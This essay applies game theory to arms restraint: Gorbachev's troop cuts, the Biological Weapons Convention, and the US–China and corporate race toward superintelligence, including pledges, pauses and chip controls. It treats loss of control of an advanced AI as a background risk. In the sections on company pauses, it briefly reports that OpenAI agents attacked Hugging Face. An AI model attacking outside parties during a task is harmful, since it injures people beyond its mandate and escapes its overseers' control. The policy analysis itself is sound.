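Gorbachev's decision to cut first has two main explanations. He may have thought that the Soviet Union would be better off with a smaller army even if NATO cut nothing. In that case he preferred restraining alone to joint competition, and joint restraint to both, because NATO cuts would have been a further gain. Or he may have risked restraining alone in the hope that NATO would follow, which makes sense only if he preferred joint restraint to joint competition. Either way, he was not in Deadlock over conventional forces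 in Europe. The inference is weaker if he mainly wanted credit for going first, since a negotiated cut would have brought him less of it.

Gorbachev's troop cuts do not clearly show that he would have kept a truce without enforcement. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and a leader who wanted a rest before resuming the race might also have sent half a million soldiers home. But the choice of units is evidence against that explanation. Cutting any soldiers would have saved money, while a government that still hoped to attack would have been especially reluctant to lose forward tank divisions and river-crossing units.

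Kydd argues that Gorbachev's overtures won cooperation only when they required the Soviet Union to make sacrifices, as the withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe did. In his account, these sacrifices led American leaders to conclude that the Soviet Union preferred cooperation.

The size of a sacrifice may not fully explain whether it reassures a rival. Khrushchev's government announced cuts of 1.2 million men in 1956 and again in 1960, each more than twice as large as Gorbachev's in 1988. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, studied nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, including all three troop cuts. He classes the American assessment as correct in five cases, including 1960 and 1988, and incorrect in four, including 1956. He argues that officials look for signs that a foreign leader has put his own political position at risk, for instance by going against the interests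 of his army. If he is right, even a cut that requires a large sacrifice from the country may persuade nobody when its leader takes no political risk.

Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational interests affect which indicators people find credible, so a president and his intelligence agencies can draw different conclusions from the same troop cut.

Gorbachev's preferences are a poor guide to what Soviet leaders wanted in earlier decades. Jervis thinks the Cold War could end only after fundamental changes in the Soviet Union, including Gorbachev's abandonment of the idea that world politics was a class struggle. American preferences seem to have changed too, and American officials may have become less willing to settle just as Soviet leaders became more willing. Revisionists complain that the United States answered Gorbachev's concessions with further demands. Jervis claims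 that American officials would have given up further gains in exchange for security, except in the final years, when victory was in sight.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and confined American research to defence. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, but provided no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

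Nixon acted more than two years before the treaty and had no means of checking what the Soviet Union was doing. As with Gorbachev's cuts, the likely explanations all imply that R ranked above P. But the United States had little to lose. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons were of much military use to a country with nuclear ones, and worried that poorer countries might acquire them cheaply. Lone restraint was probably better than joint competition for this weapon, but American officials certainly did not see nuclear disarmament that way. The renunciation is therefore poor evidence of what the United States wanted in the nuclear race.

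How to read Soviet conduct depends on what Soviet officials believed. If they thought the American programme had ended, they chose lone competition over joint restraint, which rules out a Stag Hunt but fits either a Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock. If they thought the Americans were continuing in secret, they were choosing between joint competition and lone restraint, and all three games remain possible.

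Some evidence supports the second account. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had thought the American renunciation was a sham. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argued that American intelligence had encouraged this belief in the late 1960s by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret programme. But the belief was also a convenient excuse for people whose careers depended on biological weapons, and it is hard to know how many Politburo members shared it.

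Soviet willingness to accept inspections would have been a better test of intentions than the Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention, because any cheat could sign. But Coe and Vaynman's work on monitoring suggests that a government may refuse inspections for reasons other than cheating. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the army's responsibility only in 1992. That year Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in principle to visit one another's facilities, but they never settled the terms for visiting military ones. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention, arguing that inspections would put its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats.

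## Test case: governments and the AI race

The United States and China are competing over artificial intelligence while their leaders talk about managing its dangers together. Even the winner could suffer a catastrophe, because an advanced AI system might escape its owner's control and harm everyone. A government's view of how likely and how severe this catastrophe would be can change which strategic game it is playing. An analyst therefore needs to know how the government sees the risk as well as what it does.

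### How large the risk has to be

In August 2026 a philosophy teacher posted a simple model of the race on the internet forum LessWrong, under the title *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses W. If both try, each has an even chance of finishing first. Whoever finishes first loses control of its system with probability p, and then both sides lose D. The payoffs are

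T = (1 − p)W − pD

R = 0

P = −pD

S = −(1 − p)W − pD.

P is above S unless catastrophe is certain, so a side that expects its rival to build should build too. R is above P whenever there is any risk at all, so both sides prefer a joint pause to a race. That leaves the order of T and R. If the rival pauses, building pays only while

p < W/(W + D).

Below this threshold the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and above it a Stag Hunt.

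| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Threshold | Game if p is 5% | Game if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to W | 50% | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 9 times W | 10% | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
| 99 times W | 1% | Stag Hunt | Stag Hunt |

Two officials who both put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent can disagree about whether a truce would need penalties, because one thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good and the other thinks it would be 99 times as bad.

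The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that mutual deterrence could not work for AI unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". In this model, the threshold is that high only if the loss from a catastrophe is no larger than the gain from victory. The post also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that governments which took the dangers of superintelligence seriously would also see how much they could win, so any arms control agreement would be very unstable. That is a fair point about W, but if a government's estimates of W and D rise in proportion, the threshold does not change.

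A truce can be hard to reach even in a Stag Hunt. A side should pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above (1 − p)W/(pD). When D is nine times W, that minimum is 44 per cent if p is 20 per cent, but 90 per cent if p is 11 per cent, just above the threshold for a Stag Hunt. The post notes that this threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race, but the assurance a side needs does. If the harm from losing is three times W instead of W, the 44 per cent rises to 62.

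### When a leader prefers the race

The model assumes that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good. If losing is less bad than that, an even contest has a positive average payoff, and for low values of p the game becomes Deadlock, in which both sides prefer a race to a joint pause. For example, if losing is half as bad as winning is good and D is still nine times W, the game is Deadlock when p is below about 2.7 per cent.

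A side can also be in Deadlock because it is ahead. If it has four chances in five of finishing first, and losing costs W as before, it prefers the race whenever p is below 6.25 per cent. Its rival, with the same view of the risks, would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma and would welcome an enforceable pause. An American official and a Chinese one could agree about every danger and still disagree about a treaty, only because American companies are ahead.

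One commenter on the post pointed out that W might be larger than D, since the winner could use the resources of the whole universe for its own ends, but doubted that real decision-makers reason that way. If W were three times D, the threshold would be 75 per cent. The commenter added that early superintelligence could allow an individual leader to live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The author replied that government officials do not currently take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might. The commenter expected officials to start doing so at about the time they start taking extinction seriously, in which case W and D would rise together.

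Another complication favours restraint. In the basic model, only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. The author accepts that if the loser's system can too, then at high values of p each side should hold back regardless of what its rival does, because a second dangerous system only adds to the risk.

### Other assumptions, other games

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made a similar argument earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She starts with an ordinary arms race in which a side loses 1 by building and takes 10 from its rival if it builds alone. She then adds a 50 per cent chance that building destroys everything, in which case each side loses 10. The payoffs become −1 for building alone (T), 0 for mutual restraint (R), −6 when both build (P) and −10 for holding back alone (S), which makes the game a Stag Hunt. With her payoffs, the game is a Prisoner's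 Dilemma if the risk is below 45 per cent, and restraint is best whatever the rival does if the risk is above 90 per cent. Grace says her numbers are made up and real ones would put the boundaries elsewhere.

She also describes a case in which a side should slow down even though its rival is racing and the chance of doom is only 7 per cent. Half of the side's safety work makes the rival's system safer too, and for the side that benefit outweighs its lost chance of winning. It therefore prefers slowing down alone to both sides racing, a ranking that none of the three games allows.

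Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, assume that one of two countries will certainly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most of the work that now requires human thought. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if

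(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game with the Stag Hunt ranking if c is larger. Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2. The left side is then 2.4. With c at 1, the payoffs are T = 7.4, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 2.6, a Prisoner's Dilemma. With c at 3, T falls to 5.4, P to 3 and S to 0.6 while R stays at 6, so neither country gains by accelerating alone.

Despite their report's title, Abraham and colleagues don't show that the United States and China are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because they don't estimate A, B, c or x. Their model also can't show that the two countries want a truce. In the model, the gain from both holding back rather than both racing (R − P) always equals c, and they assume c is positive because they find it implausible that haste would make AGI better for everyone. An official who thought delay did more harm than haste would have a negative c and be in Deadlock.

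"Restraint" also means different things in the two models. In the LessWrong post it means not building superintelligence at all, while in the RAND report it means building AGI more carefully. A government could prefer a slow race to a fast one but still prefer a fast race to a permanent halt, so an analyst who claims that a government wants restraint has to say which kind.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that keep to a chosen pace until AGI arrives and collect returns from lesser advances in the meantime. With c at 1, accelerating alone gains 1.4 in one round. If the chance of AGI is 10 per cent in each round, joint restraint is stable only if the baseline pace earns at least 0.16 more per round than accelerating alone would. At 50 per cent, it has to earn 1.4 more, so in this version a truce becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer.

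Other researchers start from different assumptions and model the race as different games. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. It argues that a race would then risk war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, so states face a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both countries end up sabotaging each other. In its model, new weapons, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and repeated play all make matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes risks to both countries that build up over time.

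These disagreements are mostly about what to put into the models, and the governments' conduct cannot resolve them. A government may even be wrong about its own interests. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the competitors to cities that each hurry to pull in a wooden horse before their enemies do. Their hurry does not show that the horses contain treasure. A commenter objected that if a rival builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, everyone else is at its mercy. That is a good reason to fear S, but a city might still prefer that all the horses stay outside.

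### What Washington and Beijing say

President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called it "almost completely good" but added that it had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful".

Because an international rule would bind China too, opposing one is some evidence about R and P. Trump's words fit Deadlock, especially if he thinks the risk is small and the American lead is large. They also fit a president in a Prisoner's Dilemma who expects China to cheat or dislikes the idea of foreign inspectors in American companies. He may also not want to seem eager for a deal before negotiating one. His call for care suggests he puts the risk above zero, but he has given no number, and the model's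 threshold could be 1 per cent or 50. Asking him whether he would accept limits if someone could guarantee China's compliance would help separate these explanations.

Other American politicians want something different. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If such a law bound only American companies, a legislator who supported it would have to believe that American restraint alone is better than a race, or expect other countries to follow.

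The two governments have meanwhile started to talk. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their teams discussed AI in September during trade consultations. A few days later, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. Beijing described the talks in terms of advancing the technology, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

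Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims in a speech before the Shenzhen meeting. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also said in the speech that the countries should have no illusions about their differences.

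A government with any of the three rankings would want a warning channel, since a false alarm could hurt both countries. If two governments agree to one, that is evidence that they fear accidents and misunderstandings, but hardly any evidence that they want to slow down. Exchanging test methods could matter more, because if both governments came to trust the same tests, their estimates of p might converge, and each would know more about what the other believed. But a government might also join such an exchange to find out how far its rival had got, or to keep trade talks friendly.

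### The pledge on military decisions

After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

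This is the nearest thing to joint restraint in the recent record, but an analyst can infer little from it about the wider race. A president who wants to control his own armed forces would keep a human involved whatever the other side did, so he gives up nothing by making the pledge. The pledge also covers only major operations, and neither side has an obvious way to check how the other makes its decisions. Bessent himself said the agreement had nothing to do with competition.

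The pledge would be better evidence of what the two governments want if keeping it meant giving up an advantage, which it might. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He also warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A detailed list of the decisions each side reserves for people, with some way to check it, would be a much better sign that both governments prefer restraint here.

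Xi's words in Shenzhen were broader. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua said that he urged Trump to work with China to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". He gave up nothing by saying this, but it shows that Beijing is willing to name the danger on which the threshold depends. He may also be sincere, because China is behind, and in the model with an uneven race the side that is behind prefers a joint pause at every level of risk. If China drew level or took the lead, the same government with the same fears might prefer racing to a pause.

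### Chips

American export controls restrict which AI chips China can buy. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which The Straits Times describes as the company's second-tier AI chip. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

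These controls hold back the rival and leave the United States free to compete, which an actor in any of the three games would want. Even a government that wanted a truce would have reason to impose them while there was no truce, particularly if it feared losing. Bessent gave such a reason when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The controls may still change what Washington wants, because a larger lead makes Deadlock more likely.

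Reading the exceptions as restraint would be just as risky. The United States may license the H200 because Nvidia wants to sell it, or to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. China has ordered few of them, but that may not mean it lacks interest in racing. Bessent says the reason is that China is building its own chip industry. A country that expected further restrictions would do that whether or not it wanted a race.

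### If only the Americans slowed down

Washington's fear of restraining alone depends on what Chinese laboratories would do next. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published an analysis of that question. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies often delay releasing their best models.

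The gap is so small partly because Chinese laboratories learn from American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and they buy data cheaply once it is no longer new. The think tank IFP estimated that American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that lead. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or on automated research would reduce the lead, but the author doubts that they would eliminate it.

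These are rough estimates, and the situation is changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, Chinese laboratories are already getting less help, and an American slowdown would hold them back less. But the safeguards may not last, and they work less well for coding, where the code a model writes and many of the actions it takes remain visible.

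If the analysis is right, S is less bad for the United States than people usually assume. If an American government accepted the analysis and kept racing, fear of being overtaken would be a weaker explanation, and an analyst should take Deadlock, or a low estimate of the danger, more seriously. Officials who have not accepted the analysis may still be acting out of fear. An analyst could learn nothing about what Beijing wants from a Chinese slowdown of this kind, because a laboratory that slows down when it has nothing to copy has not chosen restraint.

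### A pause that governments could accept or refuse

A concrete proposal for a pause would test more directly than anything above whether both governments prefer R to P. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, described one in the newspaper Mint in October 2026. States would stop production of chips that can train new frontier models and allow only chips that run approved ones. They would then phase out the older chips. The plan relies on bottlenecks in the supply chain, since only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and its mirrors come from a single German firm. Anyone who cheated would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years and would have to disguise the work. The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more, because governments would know that breaking it meant losing the benefits later. They concede that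 leaders may lack the patience and that the plan requires a thorough count of existing chips.

If a government accepted both the plan and the monitoring, that would be strong evidence that it prefers joint restraint. A refusal would be harder to interpret. American laboratories have far more chips than Chinese ones, so China might object to any period in which both sides kept the chips they had, and the United States might object to giving up its advantage. Each government's counter-offer would reveal more than its first answer. A government that wanted a pause on fairer terms would propose a different timetable for retiring the old chips, while a government in Deadlock would have no reason to propose a timetable its rival might accept.

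## Test case: AI companies

AI companies also compete while talking about restraint, but they outnumber the governments in the race and are chasing a commercial prize. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the companies' race to build AGI. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays arrival. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, the model assumes that companies see enormous value in being first and that AGI built unsafely could be catastrophic for everyone.

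In the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies makes the race riskier, because each company puts a larger share into speed to outpace the others. Above a critical number of companies, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for each of them, but they still race. Dziuda argues that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well race and hope to win.

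A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this affects what companies want. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it first, and every company loses 50 in a catastrophe, even those that stayed out of the race. Each racing company is equally likely to win. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if one company races, 20 per cent if two do, 48 per cent if seven do and 50 per cent if eight do.

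| Average payoff to one company | Two companies | Eight companies |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone (T) | 85 | 85 |
| Nobody builds AGI (R) | 0 | 0 |
| All race (P) | 30 | −18.75 |
| It stays out while the rest race (S) | −5 | −24 |

With eight companies this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each would be better off if nobody built AGI, but none gains by dropping out. With two companies it is Deadlock, because each prefers the race to a world without AGI. Both might still want a slower race, because if they took more care and halved the risk to 10 per cent, each would get 40 instead of 30. A company can therefore sincerely support a slowdown and oppose a halt.

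Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that companies may call for regulation out of self-interest, because common rules relieve the pressure to keep up by sacrificing safety. A company with that motive still has the preference it claims, since it would rather all companies show restraint than all compete.

### Whether rivals would follow

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can sometimes make the whole race safer by committing to a slower pace, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. A company that believes this has a reason to commit first. If it refuses, that is better evidence of what it wants than ordinary racing, in which it takes its rivals' pace as given.

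Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one lab slowing down first. In the paper's main example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario and is not an estimate of the real risk. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. All three labs would gain from the common rule, but that follows from Gan's assumptions and is not evidence about real companies.

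*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government to make them. In its model, a disaster can happen only when the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Suppose that profits would grow by 8 per cent a year if both companies raced, and by 4 per cent if both kept to the speed of safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, keeping to the slower speed is better for both only if that risk is above about 4 per cent a year. Two executives who estimated the risk at 1 and 10 per cent a year would therefore disagree about whether to slow down together, even if they agreed about everything else.

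In this model, racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low. When risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, so two companies could keep racing even though both would rather slow down and neither would need a penalty to keep to a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress until they release a product, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A company that wants a truce therefore has reason to publish its internal progress.

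### What executives and staff say

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke in favour of a pause that everyone joined. He was ranking mutual restraint (R) above mutual competition (P), which is the relevant comparison, and Google's competing could neither confirm nor refute that ranking. But he gave up nothing by saying this, and he could safely assume that the others were not about to join. He also cannot commit Google's parent company to a pause on his own.

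In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Fudenberg and Koh report more than 1,300 signatures by late September. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that going slower would help but that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. His comment implies R > P > S, which fits both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

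The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown and were not calling for one now. That made signing easier, even for someone who hopes that nobody will ever use the tools for slowing down. The signatures are still useful evidence of what staff want, since staff have less reason than a chief executive to please investors. They are weaker evidence of what the companies want, because most signatories cannot decide how fast their employers go.

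Amodei has said the most. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He cited AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. He added that pacing did not mean halting, and that coordination would give developers time without requiring them to give up their commercial advantage. A company in a Prisoner's Dilemma would want this, but so might a company that was ahead and wanted to keep its lead.

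Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. The worry about authoritarian states is a reason not to pause alone, and it would disappear if those states paused too. The benefits would be lost even if everyone paused. If the benefits alone are enough to rule out a pause, Amodei prefers even the present race to a pause that everyone joins.

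Mowshowitz complains that the essay doesn't say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. He wants Amodei to answer, and presumes the answer is no. A clear no would put Amodei in Deadlock over a halt, like either company in the two-company example. He could still be sincere about wanting a slower race, which is all he has claimed to want.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same distinction in September. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes him as saying that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'". He accepted that pacing would mean going more slowly than OpenAI could. In 2023, according to The Decoder, he and two colleagues had already argued that the public should decide the limits of powerful AI democratically, while defending the decision to build it. Their consistency since then makes a sudden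 change of heart less likely but adds little evidence of sincerity, because the same statement was about as easy to make the second time.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI judges which projects qualify, so it can easily decide that none does. The promise also applies only when OpenAI is losing the race, which is when it would give up the least by stopping.

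In April 2025 OpenAI added a condition that works in the other direction. Its revised Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under this clause OpenAI may compete on safeguards if a rival does, which is consistent with P above S, as in all three games. If OpenAI also keeps its safeguards whenever its rivals keep theirs, it behaves like the conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiment. However, OpenAI can rewrite the framework because it is the company's own policy.

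Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but from October 2024 the policy said that Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required if another frontier developer passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay only while it has a lead. The old exception was already consistent with P above S, and the new version goes further by making any delay depend on how far ahead Anthropic is. The change is some evidence that Anthropic fears restraining itself alone, or that it has become less confident that rivals would follow its example. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would welcome a pause that bound every developer.

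In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, and promised to help build the systems for doing so credibly (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, reads this as a pledge to slow down only if every rival did. It says Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse. That is a fair objection to treating the pledge as a sacrifice, but if Anthropic keeps its promise to work on verification, that work would make the condition easier to meet.

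A May 2026 proposal would move the conditional promise from companies to their researchers. Each researcher's promise can depend on how many others join. Suppose 1,000 researchers each tell a trusted intermediary how many colleagues would have to stop frontier work before they would stop too. If 600 of them give numbers no higher than 599, those 600 can stop together, even if none would have stopped first. The intermediary could keep the names secret until then to protect people who are afraid to speak up in front of colleagues or employers.

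The numbers researchers name would also help show what they want. A researcher who sincerely pledges to stop if 599 others do would rather stop with them than carry on while they stop. Writing an essay about the dangers of racing does not show that preference. However, the pledge would be hard to enforce, and companies could hire replacements. It would also matter less as AI systems took over more of the research.

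### What holding back has cost

Anthropic has announced the longest of these delays in training. On 30 November, Amodei said it had postponed pretraining, the expensive first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time.

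If Anthropic slowed down in the hope that its rivals would follow, it prefers joint restraint to joint competition, as Gorbachev's troop cuts showed he did. But it may have had other reasons. Anthropic is using the time partly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, which a company that cared only about profit would also want to do. And if its lead was longer than six weeks, it could pause and still finish first.

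Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot check the delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The blog also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October. That makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also means the November essay told investors little they didn't already know.

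The rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the essay is a poor measure of what the delay cost. The 15.9 per cent gain does not suggest that investors saw a large sacrifice, but the shares had been trading for only eleven days, and funds that follow MSCI's share indexes had to buy them that day.

The company's speed before the delay matters too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks, it would make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed. The delay may set Anthropic back relative to its rivals and still leave it moving much faster than a year earlier.

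Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. It exempts safety research and decides for itself what qualifies. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. We would expect a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma to accept less restraint alone than it would vote for as a common rule, so the gap doesn't make Amodei a hypocrite. But a company that expected Congress to do nothing might also ask for 90 days to look responsible. Observers could learn more from whether Anthropic lengthened its own wait when a competitor adopted one.

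Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In October, according to Tech Trenches, he wrote that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That delay was longer than the one he announced in November, but it may have had more to do with the model's hacking abilities than with the race.

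OpenAI has paused too. In August it stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a 30 November post, *People must remain in control of the future*, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

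The obvious alternative explanation for the pauses is that OpenAI was fixing a fault. Its agents had attacked another company in July, and any developer might stop to repair its systems after that, if only to avoid lawsuits. The pauses show that OpenAI will accept some delay to avoid dangerous accidents in its own research. They would be better evidence about the race if OpenAI had continued them after finishing the repairs.

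Independent evaluators could make claims of this kind easier to check. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI promised the same. Mowshowitz says neither company has provided the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect, but he still thinks the evaluators are doing useful work. A company may limit access to hide a violation or to protect trade secrets, as states may when they limit arms control inspections. It could allow checks without exposing its secrets by letting evaluators confirm the dates of training runs but not see how the models work.

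### Laws they support and oppose

Companies reveal more when they take sides on a law that would bind them and their rivals. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. OpenAI opposed it and argued that Congress should legislate instead. Google and Meta objected too. After legislators adopted some of its suggestions, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns OpenAI's rival xAI, supported the bill. The governor's decision was in doubt until he vetoed it, so these positions could have affected the outcome.

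OpenAI's opposition to the bill is some evidence that it does not strongly prefer joint restraint, but a company could want restraint and still think a state law would burden it without slowing competitors elsewhere. The bill also required safety plans and did not limit how fast companies could develop AI, so a company's position on it is weak evidence of its views on a pause.

Since then, Anthropic has mostly favoured binding rules. In 2025, Amodei opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, as Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* reports. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company has supported several state laws that require companies to publish their safety practices, and it opposes overriding state laws without a federal law at least as strong as its own proposals. In November, Amodei went further and asked Congress to require risk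 assessments, outside testing and limits on AI that builds its own successors. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply, which a company seeking only a legal shield would be unlikely to request.

He also supports tighter controls on chip exports to China. Those controls would slow a rival without slowing Anthropic, so his support for them isn't evidence that the company wants joint restraint.

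In their post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman call for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that more cautious companies do not fall behind. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. A company with any of the three rankings could endorse standards that nobody enforces, so their post is little evidence of which game the companies are playing.

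OpenAI has made one useful concession by starting to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although competitors could learn from the figures. A company that wanted rivals to restrain their pace together would have reason to make its progress visible in this way. But OpenAI calculates the figures with its own code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and its chief scientist acknowledges that they are hard to compare between labs.

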